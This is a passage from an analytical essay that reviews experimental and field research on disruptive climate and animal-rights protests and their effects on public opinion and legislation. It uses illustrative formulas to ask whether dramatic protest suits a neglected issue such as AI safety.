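James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, thinks these experiments leave out the main reason for protesting dramatically, which is to reach many more people. According to the notes in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he argues that the researchers made sure every participant heard about a protest, whether it was moderate or extreme, but few people hear about a moderate protest outside an experiment. An extreme protest may therefore achieve more even if it persuades each person less.

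A simple formula shows when this is right:

change in opinion = share of people reached × average change among those reached

Imagine that researchers measure support for a cause on a 100-point scale. The figures below are invented.

| Protest | Share reached | Average change among them | Change across the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1% | +2 points | +0.02 points |
| Blockade that mildly persuades | 40% | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
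| Blockade that puts people off | 40% | −1 point | −0.4 points |

The blockade would match the march's effect on the whole public if it moved the people it reached by an average of only 0.05 points, and any larger gain would beat the march. But if it puts people off on average, reaching more people loses more support.

Ozden's other criticism is that five of the six experiments lacked a control group that saw no protest. Without one, an experiment can compare two protests but can't show whether either gained or lost support. In the table, the march moved people by 2 points and the persuasive blockade by 0.5, a difference of 1.5. If the march had moved people by 0.5 and the blockade by −1, the difference would also be 1.5. An experiment that compared only the two protests couldn't distinguish these cases, even though the blockade helps the cause in the first and damages it in the second.

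Under the formula, a no-protest group seems useful even to activists who have already decided to protest. They need to know whether the dramatic option has a positive effect per person, because that determines whether they should want a large audience. Ozden therefore seems to concede too much when he says that such a group might not be very informative because activists usually choose between a moderate protest and an extreme one, rather than whether to protest.

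The Trump experiment appears to be the only one that included such a group, and its result goes against Ozden, since the blockade increased support for Trump, whom the protesters opposed. If real blockades have the same effect, publicity would make the damage worse. But this is a single result from a small sample, about a politician on whom most Americans already had firm views.

The formula also has to be applied separately to each outcome. A blockade might make 40% of the public think more about an issue but agree slightly less with the protesters, and reaching more people would then increase both effects.

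### Comparing protest with no protest

More recent experiments have included people who saw no protest. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes two by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt. One used news coverage of activists blocking a Danish road to protest against new motorways, and the other used coverage of activists interrupting a televised snooker match in Britain. Half of the participants read an article about the protest. All participants then answered an open question about the most important political issues, followed by questions about climate policy.

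People who had read about a protest were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. They were also less supportive of the activists' demands, and in the Danish case they became more supportive of new motorways. Their general concern about climate change and their willingness to act on it did not change. Vandeweerdt found that the gain in attention was considerably larger than the loss of support, but the two are hard to weigh against each other. The loss of support matters more to an activist who mainly wants to stop one motorway than to one who wants people to talk about the climate.

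A larger trial, which also tested real news coverage, gave a somewhat better result for protesters. Vandeweerdt and a co-author, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years. They drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. They then compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. These are preliminary results:

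| Measure | No article | After one article |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment among the country's top problems | 13% | about 26% |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | about 50% |
| Agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | about 49% |

Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change. The rise in policy support can be reconciled with the earlier experiments because the trial asked about key environmental policies in general, such as ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, whereas the earlier experiments asked about the protesters' specific demands. People could resent a road-blocker's demand to stop building a motorway and still be reminded that they want cleaner cars.

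Vandeweerdt and her co-author suggest that the fall in environmentalist identity may reflect people distancing themselves from the protesters more than a loss of concern for the environment. They lean towards thinking the protests helped overall. When they asked twelve colleagues which result mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one towards identity, and five thought it too uncertain to judge.

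The large increase in mentions of the environment should be interpreted cautiously, because people who have just read about an environmental protest will have the environment in mind, and an article about a flood might have had the same effect. Like the experiments with AI headlines, the trial can't show how long the effect of a single article lasts.

Davis has tested more directly whether dislike of protesters spreads to their cause. He and his students kept the protest the same but gave some people a more hostile news report about it. Hostile reports made people like the protesters less without reducing support for their demands. Davis reports the same result for protests about racial justice, abortion rights and climate change, among British, American and Polish participants.

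If so, the link between disliking protesters and rejecting their cause is weaker than Feinberg and colleagues imply, at least when protest is nonviolent. But Davis changed the tone of the newspaper report and kept the protesters' actions the same. Readers may discount a newspaper's sneering more easily than a report that a blockade had held up an ambulance. In 2022 he described the work as still being prepared for publication, and he gave no sample sizes.

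Another pair of experiments, with Australian participants, had similar results. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less, as Feinberg and colleagues would predict, but support for the climate cause did not fall.

### What happened to opinion during real protests

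Field studies track public opinion as protests happen and the news covers them. They measure reach and persuasion together, which is what Ozden wanted, but they can less easily rule out other causes of a change in opinion.

In April 2019, the climate group Extinction Rebellion blocked five central London road junctions for ten days, and the police made more than 1,000 arrests. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 832 British adults before the protests, 540 of them again during the protests and 442 afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%. Environmental concern rose by about 0.16 standard deviations between the first survey and the last, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Average support for disruptive protest didn't change significantly,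 but opinions about it became more polarised.

Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 other people during the first two days of the protests, before most of these participants had seen any coverage. Each participant was shown a BBC clip, an Extinction Rebellion video, a *Daily Mail* article or, in the control group, a clip about Shakespeare's house. The Extinction Rebellion video raised support for disruption by about 0.6 standard deviations and the BBC clip raised it slightly, while the *Daily Mail* article didn't change it. None of the three changed concern about the environment, so the experiment doesn't confirm that news of the protests caused the rise in concern in the survey.

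School strikes and a widely watched David Attenborough documentary could also have contributed to that rise. Kenward and Brick still think the protests were probably part of the cause, partly because the share of people who named the environment among the country's top three issues in a separate YouGov poll rose sharply at that time, from roughly 17% to 27%. Extinction Rebellion paid for the study and Kenward took part in the protests, but the two researchers committed to their main analyses before carrying them out, and the data are public.

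The most convincing field evidence comes from Germany. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) uses a large household survey conducted throughout the year. It compares answers from the 14 days before and after each of 17 climate protests between 2016 and 2020 that appeared on the main evening news. The survey's organisers plan the interviews well in advance, so whether a person answers just before or just after a protest is largely chance.

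In 24,535 responses, the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points after a protest. The increase was 1.6 points after confrontational protests, such as blockades of coal mines, and 1.0 points after the school strikes and marches of Fridays for Future, though the difference could be due to chance. Brehm and Gruhl found no significant fall in concern in any group, including people on the political right. Concern was still elevated about five weeks later.

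The researchers checked whether something other than the protests could explain the result. They found no effect when they used invented protest dates. Concern about pensions, immigration and most other issues didn't change significantly, but concern about crime rose by 1.1 points. That rise might be chance, since they tested many issues, but seeing activists break the law may also have made people think about crime.

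The 1.2-point rise is small, but about 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015, which left little room for an increase. It also doesn't measure whether people liked the protesters or supported particular policies. Because Brehm and Gruhl chose only protests that reached the evening news, their results don't show what happens when a blockade gets no coverage. Their data end before activists in Germany began gluing themselves to roads in large numbers.

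*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) used the same household survey to study those later protests, by a group called Last Generation. It compared people in places where the group had protested with people elsewhere over the same days, and found no significant effect on worry about the climate or support for the Green Party. But only 1,068 respondents lived near one of the 29 usable protests, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about six points in climate worry to a rise of about twelve. The comparison also misses any effect that national news, which is how most people hear about a blockade, had on both groups.

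Streyczek found that environmental concern and Green support rose a day or two before the protests, mostly among people who followed the news daily. Activists and the public may both have been reacting to the same stories, a problem that could affect all studies of this kind. Brehm and Gruhl's result doesn't seem to have this problem, since leaving out the last week before each protest made their estimate slightly larger.

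Britain's Just Stop Oil, a much less popular group, demanded an end to new oil and gas licences and began blocking refineries and fuel depots on 1 April 2022. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey about 2,000 people on 29 March and again on 9 and 19 April, and reported the results in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*. By the last survey, 63% had heard of the protests. Only 18% supported them, and 56% opposed them.

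Yet support for the group's goals barely moved, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, and concern about climate change stayed the same. Given the margin of error, support for the goals could have fallen by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. Even if the fall came entirely from the 63% who knew about the protests, their support would have dropped by only about 0.05 standard deviations on average. A large immediate backfire therefore looks unlikely, unless some other event was raising support at the same time.

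The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a major report on 4 April and the British government published an energy strategy two days later, while the war in Ukraine dominated the news. Willingness to take part in climate activism rose slightly, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Social Change Lab corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested.

| Study | Protests | People surveyed | Change in views on the cause |
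|---|---|---|---|
| Kenward and Brick | Extinction Rebellion, London, 2019 | 832 before, 442 after | Concern up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Brehm and Gruhl | 17 German protests, 2016–2020 | 24,535 responses | Share concerned up 1.2 points |
| Social Change Lab | Just Stop Oil, April 2022 | About 2,000 in each survey | No significant change |
| Streyczek | 29 Last Generation protests, 2022 | 1,068 near a protest | No significant change, but imprecise |

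*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines whether there was a backlash between the group's launch and March 2025, when it announced the end of its disruptive protests. In that time, Just Stop Oil received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. The group stayed unpopular, with 16% of the public viewing it favourably in 2023, but public concern about climate change hardly changed.

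Opinion on new oil and gas licences moved against Just Stop Oil for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025 the balance had swung back. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the Conservative government, which argued that new licences were a matter of energy security. Most of the people who changed their minds were Conservative voters, and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. In a small survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 of them could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

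This reading is plausible, but it may understate the protesters' responsibility. Ministers used Just Stop Oil to justify the new licences and called the Labour Party its "political wing". An unpopular group can damage its cause by giving opponents a convenient target, even when few voters connect the protests with the policy. Nobody can tell how the government would have argued if Just Stop Oil had not existed.

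### Why experiments and field studies disagree

Reviews of the field evidence are fairly favourable to protest. In *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that climate activism moves public opinion and media coverage in a pro-climate direction, though the effect varies with context and tactics. Commons Library's summary for campaigners, also titled *The impacts of climate activism*, adds that even disruptive protests rarely reduced overall support for climate policies. But the 2025 review covers legal marches and school strikes as well as blockades, so its overall finding doesn't measure the effect of disruption alone. Thomas-Walters is also an activist with Extinction Rebellion, according to the environmental news site Grist.

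Separating the three reactions resolves some of the apparent conflict with Feinberg and colleagues. People disliked disruptive protesters in both the experiments and the field studies. In the experiments, the most consistent losses were in support for the movement, whereas the field studies mostly measured concern about the issue. Just Stop Oil could therefore be as unpopular as the experiments would lead us to expect without making people less worried about the climate.

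The length of exposure probably matters too. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* that the studies with negative results have mostly been laboratory experiments with fictional groups. Participants meet an unfamiliar group once and respond minutes later, when annoyance may be strongest. In real life, people hear about the same group for months and may get used to it or stop paying attention. This explanation is reasonable, but few studies have followed people long enough to test it.

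The way a protest is presented could make it more or less damaging to support than experiments suggest. Researchers usually write short, neutral descriptions, but newspaper coverage is often much more hostile, so experiments may understate the harm. Berglund and colleagues found that the *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles mentioning Just Stop Oil over about two years. In their samples of British press articles, the share that quoted the activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. On the other hand, a supporter who watches the activists' own video on social media gets a better impression than a neutral summary would give.

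Other events can mislead field researchers in either direction, as the Attenborough documentary and the war in Ukraine show. Conclusions about the same protests can also depend on the survey question. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes* (2022), by Kountouris and Williams, is a study of the 2019 London protests. Kenward and Brick cite it as evidence that opposition to national climate measures fell, while Streyczek cites it as finding no effect.

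A protest's effects can also fade at different speeds. In a talk summarised by Commons Library, Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab describes research on protests that disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race. Public attitudes towards animals worsened at first, but this harm disappeared over time, and attitudes had improved after six months. An experiment that ended on the day of the race would have recorded only the initial harm. Awareness of an issue can fade too, so later results aren't always better for the protesters.

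Overall, the evidence suggests that nonviolent disruption usually makes people dislike the protesters, sometimes makes them less willing to identify with the movement, and seldom causes a large or lasting fall in support for the cause. It can increase opposition to a particular demand, as it did in the Danish motorway experiment. Where researchers have found gains in concern, those gains are small. Nearly all of this evidence comes from climate protest in rich democracies where most people already accepted that the problem was real, and results may differ for less well-known issues.

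### Violence and the choice of target

These conclusions do not extend to violence. Feinberg and colleagues put threats, property damage and road-blocking in one category, but the public treats them differently. *Do protests work*, a critical review of the research, describes a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and others of studies comparing violent with nonviolent protest. The meta-analysis found that news articles about nonviolent protests made people more likely to support the protesters' cause, though the reviewer doubts that laboratory answers carry over to real life. The studies reviewed by Thomas-Walters and colleagues likewise found that peaceful protests generally increased support more than violent ones.

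Willer cites the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an extreme case. Nearly everyone heard about it, and it may have encouraged people who were already committed, but the public overwhelmingly condemned it.

Even nonviolent protests can be received badly, because people also care about who suffers the disruption. Later in 2019, Extinction Rebellion held a protest at Canning Town in east London that disrupted poor and ethnic minority Londoners most. Kenward and Brick think it probably damaged the group's popularity, and the movement's growth tailed off afterwards. In 2023 Extinction Rebellion pledged to disrupt only the government, not the general public.

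## How an issue's salience changes what protest does

Climate change was already a familiar issue when activists began blocking roads over it, whereas far fewer people have AI safety in mind. Dramatic advocacy about AI could therefore be more useful, because there is more attention to win, but also riskier, because people may first learn about the cause from a protest.

### The case for drama on a neglected issue

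The argument that drama suits a neglected issue has four premises:

1. Few people are thinking about the issue, so attention to it has plenty of room to grow.
2. Dramatic action makes people notice the issue, while quieter action mostly doesn't.
3. Many of those who notice already lean towards the activists' view.
4. Some people who agree with a cause will give it higher priority once they are thinking about it.

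If all four hold, a movement can put more pressure on politicians without persuading anyone of anything.

Attention to AI safety has room to grow, since hardly anyone names technology of any kind as the country's main problem. But people may neglect an issue for reasons that a protest doesn't change. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can notice a blockade, understand its purpose and still rank the issue last.

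The claim that non-disruptive protest goes unnoticed has decent support. Clara Vandeweerdt, who ran the experiments on Danish and British climate protests, told the University of Copenhagen that such protest provokes no backlash but gets barely any attention, even when large numbers of people march.

Whether the public already leans toward the activists' side depends on the issue, and on AI it seems to, at least in principle. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, so some of this support may disappear once people hear what activists propose.

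The last premise is the weakest. Vandeweerdt's experiments led people to mention climate change more often but did not make them more willing to act on it. People can think about an issue for a while without changing what they ask of politicians.

### Why a first impression might cost more

The counter-argument is that people's lack of knowledge about the issue also makes dramatic protest risky. Someone who has heard about climate change for thirty years has probably made up their mind, so they learn little from one more blockade. But a person may first hear of losing control of AI in a news report about people obstructing an office. If the protesters seem unhinged, the idea may seem unhinged too, and the person has no earlier opinion to set against that impression.

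The best evidence that newcomers to AI risk are easy to persuade comes from a favorable setting. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions, for about an hour in total. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points among people who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

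These groups had given similar estimates before the event, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger increase. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If an hour with a sympathetic speaker can do this, a hostile news report might move newcomers the other way and leave them just as confident, though this is speculation. The evidence is also limited because Soares co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him.

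The two arguments are compatible, because the same person can be both easy to reach and easy to put off. The net result depends on which effect is larger.

### A worked example

Suppose political pressure on an issue is the share of the public who agree with a movement, multiplied by the share of those people who treat the issue as a priority:

pressure = share who agree × share of those who treat the issue as a priority

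Now imagine a protest that costs the movement 3 points of agreement and adds 2 points of priority. The figures are invented.

| Issue | Agree | Of those, treat it as a priority | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected, before the protest | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Neglected, after | 67% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Prominent, before the protest | 70% | 40% | 28.0% |
| Prominent, after | 67% | 42% | 28.1% |

Pressure nearly doubles on the neglected issue but hardly changes on the prominent one, because two extra points add little to 40 and the loss of supporters almost cancels out that gain.

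The gain turns into a loss if the issue is prominent enough. Write *A* for agreement and *P* for priority before the protest, *a* for the points of agreement it costs and *p* for the points of priority it adds. Pressure rises only if

*p* × *A* > *a* × (*P* + *p*)

With the numbers above, this protest stops helping once about 45% of supporters already treat the issue as a priority. The same formula gives the amount of agreement the protest could lose before pressure fell. That limit is 35 points, or half of all supporters, if 2% of supporters prioritize the issue beforehand, but just over 3 points if 40% do.

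This apparently strong case for drama on neglected issues depends on some generous assumptions. The biggest is that a protest raises priority by the same number of percentage points whatever the starting level. If it instead raises priority by a twentieth, from 2% to 2.1% or from 40% to 42%, pressure rises by about 0.5% of its starting value in both cases, and neglected issues no longer have an advantage. Nobody seems to have measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

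The example also assumes that the extra priority lasts. If priority falls back to 2% while agreement stays at 67%, pressure ends at 1.34%, slightly below where it began. Such a fall is plausible. Vandeweerdt and her co-author note that salience fluctuates more than the other attitudes they measured, so they gave the large rise in salience less weight than the smaller changes in policy support and identity.

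The formula also omits opponents. Suppose the 30% who don't agree are all opposed, and 2% of them treat the issue as a priority. Supporters who prioritise the issue then outnumber opponents who do by 0.8% of the public. If the protest raises priority to 4% on both sides, that lead grows to about 1.4%. But if it angers opponents enough that 10% of them prioritise the issue, those opponents outnumber the committed supporters, even though most of the public still agrees with the movement.

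Finally, a figure that rises from 1.4% to 2.7% has nearly doubled but is still very small, so politicians may not notice the change. A movement may need several such doublings before they do.

### What 120 academics thought

In 2023 Social Change Lab worked with Apollo Academic Surveys, which polls academics on questions in their field, to ask 120 researchers about social movements. One question was "how effective disruptive protest might be" in four situations, which combined high or low public awareness of the issue with high or low public support. "Effective" meant bringing about good outcomes overall, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions for the climate movement.

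Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) and Social Change Lab give overall results for three of the four situations. Apollo also published the individual answers of 22 academics who added comments.

| Awareness | Support | Example in the question | All respondents who said "effective" | The 22 who commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Climate change | 69% | 16 |
| High | Low | Opposition to vaccination | 30% | 10 |
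| Low | Low | Farmed animal advocacy | 48% (42% said "ineffective") | 12 |
| Low | High | Traffic safety | No figure in the written summaries | 11 |

Traffic safety is the case closest to AI safety, because people broadly agree about it but pay it little attention. Of the 22 commenters, 11 thought disruption would be effective there, 8 thought it would be ineffective, and 3 expected no effect. The commenters were somewhat more favourable to disruption than the full group in each of the other three situations, so the full group's figure for traffic safety may well be below half. This is a guess based on 22 people, but it doesn't support the idea that academics think dramatic protest works best for popular causes that get little attention.

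Public support seems to have mattered more to the respondents than awareness. For issues with high awareness, 69% expected disruption to work if support was also high, but only 30% did if support was low. Colin Davis, one of the respondents, explained that when people say they agree with the cause but not the methods, a protest has at least started a conversation the movement can win. He saw no benefit to the movement in getting people to discuss a cause most of them reject.

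A few respondents did think that dramatic protest suits neglected issues. Michelle Beyeler of the University of Zurich rated disruption highly effective for farmed animals and highly ineffective for climate change, because she thought it raises awareness but can reduce support. Colin Beck of Pomona College likewise thought disruption could win attention from an unaware public but backfire with a sympathetic one. But Beck expected it to be somewhat ineffective for traffic safety, presumably because the public already sympathizes with that movement.

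The question is hard to apply to AI because awareness is not the same as salience. Most people have heard of AI and want it regulated, so a respondent could reasonably have grouped it with climate change. A respondent thinking of loss of control, which people seldom mention unprompted, might have grouped it with traffic safety. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, struggled to imagine any issue with high support and low awareness. The closest she came was a case where people support a goal but don't know that a particular policy affects it. That describes AI safety fairly well, since people can want AI to be safe without knowing what developers are required to test.

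The survey's results also depend on who was asked. Social Change Lab listed about 100 academics whose work it rated highly or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and it asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. People who study movements for a living may overrate what movements achieve. However, 45% of respondents agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect. Social Change Lab suggests they had different protests in mind for the two questions, and most did prefer protests aimed at governments or the industry responsible.

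### The Grand National

The most thorough field study of disruptive protest on a low-salience issue examined Animal Rising's protest at the Grand National, a British horse race, on 15 April 2023. Activists from the group, which takes nonviolent direct action for animal rights in Britain, got onto the course and delayed the start. They wanted people to question the use of animals for entertainment and food. Few Britons considered this a pressing issue. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023) described animal advocacy to its academic respondents as outside the British public's top 20 issues and as having less support than action on climate change.

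The protest drew a great deal of attention. Rogers, Özden and colleagues, who studied it for Social Change Lab, counted more than 400 articles mentioning Animal Rising in a single day, and media outlets invited the group's spokespeople to over 60 interviews. Sign-ups to take action with the group had already jumped when a journalist leaked the plan, and they peaked again just before the race. In the days afterwards, donations were higher than at any earlier point that year except one day in February.

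Social Change Lab surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 after it, according to *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates. The more people had heard about the protest, the more they reported thinking about animal welfare in the past week. But they also became less likely to agree that society has a broken relationship with animals or that it should change how it treats animals used for food and entertainment, and their attitudes to vegans worsened. The small group who already held very favourable views of animals shifted in the opposite direction.

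These results are correlational. Racing fans probably followed the story most closely and had the most reason to be annoyed, which could partly explain the link between hearing about the protest and turning against its message. However, Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes an experiment with a similar result. In it, 4,757 people with above-average concern for animals read short accounts of various protests. Even in this group, disruptive protest could worsen attitudes in the short term.

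Six months after the race, the researchers surveyed 1,356 people again. Those who had heard more about the protest no longer held worse attitudes because of it. Less encouragingly for activists, Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* also reports that people were no longer thinking about animal welfare more often than before the protest.

A separate poll of 1,441 people found that attitudes to animals in general had improved over the six months. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* suggests that the anger may have worn off while the idea stayed with people, but says that other causes could explain the change. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest*, based on Social Change Lab's press release, reports that attitudes improved whether or not people knew about the protest. This makes the protest a less likely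 cause, although a protest can start a national debate that reaches people who never hear about the protest itself.

In the terms of the worked example, agreement and priority both changed for a while, then returned to roughly where they had been. If there had been a vote on animal welfare in the week after the race, voters would have been thinking about the subject more but agreeing with the activists less. By the autumn, the protest would have made little difference to public opinion. The new recruits and money may have mattered more in the long run, if the recruits stayed active.

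Protesting once a year also gives people time to calm down. Social Change Lab warns that badly received tactics, such as blockades of fast-food drive-throughs, could do cumulative damage if activists used them often. A movement that needs frequent dramatic protests to stay in the news might provoke new backlash before the last one has faded.

Just Stop Oil's first blockades offer a rough comparison from a prominent issue. Support for the group's goals did not measurably fall, which is what one would expect if support for familiar causes is harder to damage. But the benefits were also small. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports that willingness to take climate action rose less than expected, and suggests that repeated protest may bring diminishing returns. Protest seems to have changed opinion more on the neglected issue, animal advocacy, in both helpful and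 harmful ways. The two cases can't show that salience caused this difference, because far more people already agreed with climate activists than with animal activists, and the researchers measured the effects in different ways.

*Better for Animals*, a review by Animal Charity Evaluators, similarly finds that protest for animals is promising for generating discussion and mobilising existing supporters, less promising for changing public opinion, and unproven as a reliable way to win new laws.

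### Whether legislators respond

Getting people to think about an issue helps activists only if legislators eventually act on it. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, tested whether they do, using data from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States between 1974 and 2011. For each of 12 issues, they compared its share of new legislation each year with how many people named it the most important problem and how much protest it drew.

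One hypothesis was that protest amplifies the public's priorities. Legislators would mostly follow those priorities anyway, but they would follow them more closely when people were also protesting. If so, protest would do little for a neglected issue, because there would be little public concern to amplify.

Public priorities did matter. When an issue's share of "most important problem" answers was one percentage point higher, its share of legislation rose by about 0.06 points the next year. By a standard calculation from these results, the increase would grow to about 0.2 points if the higher priority lasted. A protest that permanently got another 2% of the public to name an issue as the most important problem would add about 0.4 points to its share of legislation, or less than half a law a year in a parliament that passes 100. These are averages across large, established issues, and a new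 issue might behave differently.

Protest had no significant direct effect on legislation overall, and it did not significantly amplify public priorities across all the issues combined. It did so only for unemployment, housing and education. With 12 issues tested, one such result could easily arise by chance, but three are less likely to.

The three exceptions don't quite fit the idea that protest works only on issues the public already ranks highly. Unemployment often did rank highly, but housing and education usually ranked low. According to Bernardi and colleagues, all three affect people's lives directly, so legislators may fear that they will become election issues if ignored. Job losses and electricity bills would fit this description, but loss of control over AI would not, at least until it disrupted something people use.

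None of this rules out the argument that dramatic protest makes an issue a higher priority for the public, which then moves legislators to act. Bernardi and colleagues compared the effects of protest and public priorities in the same analysis, so a protest that worked by changing those priorities could show up as an effect of the priorities. They also raise the possibility that protest influences legislators in this indirect way. Their results are stronger evidence against the hope that legislators will act on a protest the public ignores.

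Laws are also a demanding measure of protest's influence, because they come at the end of a long process. In *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues studied parliamentary questions in six western European countries and found that media coverage of protest affected which issues members raised. Asking a question is easy for a member of parliament. Dramatic protest may therefore get a neglected issue mentioned in parliament long before it gets a bill passed.

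### Starting extreme and moderating later

If dramatic protest works best when an issue is obscure, a movement might begin dramatically and become more moderate as it becomes known. *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds*, a press account of research by Feinberg and colleagues, reports a similar suggestion from the researchers, that a movement with a low profile might consider more extreme action when starting out and then moderate its tactics to keep and build support.

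The worked example supports this advice, since a movement with 2% priority can tolerate losing many more supporters than one with 40%. But the researchers did not test the sequence. Their experiments mostly resembled the early stage, in which people read about a group they don't know, and extreme action still reduced support for those groups. The advice makes sense only if the extra attention outweighs that loss.

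A movement may also find it hard to change its image. When Extinction Rebellion promised in 2023 to stop disrupting the public, many Britons presumably still thought of it as the group that blocked roads. If first impressions of an unfamiliar cause last, dramatic early protests could make later moderation less convincing.

### Where AI safety falls

In 2024, AI safety had broad but weak public support, and almost no one considered it a priority. It closely resembled the neglected issue in the worked example and traffic safety in the academics' survey. Many people had probably never considered the question before a pollster asked about it, so a dramatic protest had the most attention to gain and a real chance of setting people's first impression of the cause.

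Little had changed by 2025. Few of the people who called AI unsafe mainly feared loss of control, so an activist who counted all of them as supporters would have overestimated how many agreed with the loss-of-control argument.

By late 2026, AI had become a much more salient issue, but the salience of AI safety had risen much less. The advice about protest now depends heavily on which poll is used. With 70% agreement and the same protest as before, pressure almost triples, from 0.7% to 2.0%, if 1% of supporters treat the issue as a priority, in line with Gallup's open question. If 35% do, in line with the share of adults who counted AI among the issues that mattered to their vote, pressure rises only from 24.5% to 24.8%. The lower figure is the better guide for AI safety, because the people behind the 35% may have been thinking about jobs or data centres.

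A protest against a data centre in a town already arguing about one would therefore probably draw little extra attention and change few minds. Loss of control over AI is still closer to a neglected issue, since most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack.

The risk of a bad first impression has changed in a less obvious way. People now have firmer and more negative views of AI than they did in 2024, so they may be readier to sympathise with anyone protesting against an AI company, but they may also assume the protest is about electricity bills. If attention fades as it did after the Grand National protest, a protest about losing control of AI would be most likely to influence legislators if it took place in the weeks before a vote, because people might still remember what it was about when the vote was held.

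## How protest affects people who already agree

Most people who hear about a protest over AI safety will already want governments to regulate AI. The protest may make them agree more strongly, give the issue a higher priority, or start acting on it by donating, joining a group or changing their vote.

Pollsters usually ask about agreement, which has little room to grow among people who already agree. Suppose 1,000 people support strict controls on advanced AI, and on a five-point scale 700 "strongly agree" and 300 "agree". Their average score is 4.7, so a protest could raise it by at most 0.3. Now suppose a protest leaves their agreement unchanged but leads 50 of them to name AI as the country's chief problem and ten to join a campaign group. A poll that asked only about agreement would show no effect. An open question about priorities could detect the 50. The ten new members are only 1%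 of the sample, less than the margin of error of most polls, so the group's membership records would be better evidence.

Stated intentions are weak evidence of action, since only about one in 14 of the people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition did so. Votes are better evidence. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a study by Valentin (2022), which found that local Fridays for Future protests raised the Green Party's vote share in German districts by 2.16% at the 2021 election. The fund finances disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in favourable studies. The protests in this study were mostly school strikes and marches. Climate activists also tend to live where the Greens are already popular, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the protests.

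### Whose opinions change

Bugden tested the effect of prior views directly in *Does Climate Protest Work?* (2020), a survey experiment with 1,421 Americans. Some read about a peaceful march, some about civil disobedience, and a control group about neither. Marches increased support for the climate movement among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience increased it only among Democrats. Both effects appeared only among people most certain that humans are changing the climate. Republicans didn't respond to either kind of protest, and Bugden found no backfire in any group. But each combination of text and political group averaged at most about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small backfire among Republicans.

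A much larger study of real protests found a similar pattern. *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (Reny and Newman, 2021) used a daily survey of 378,507 Americans to study the protests after police killed George Floyd in May 2020. It compared answers from just before and just after 28 May, the day after protests spread across the country. Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale (27% of a standard deviation), and belief that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale (16% of a standard deviation).

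Almost all of the change in opinion came from strong Democrats and people with low racial prejudice. Conservatives and more prejudiced people either didn't change their views or changed them slightly and briefly. Average opinion therefore moved towards the protesters, while the country became more divided. The shift among sympathisers shrank considerably over the following weeks, but several months later they still viewed the police less favourably than they had before Floyd's death.

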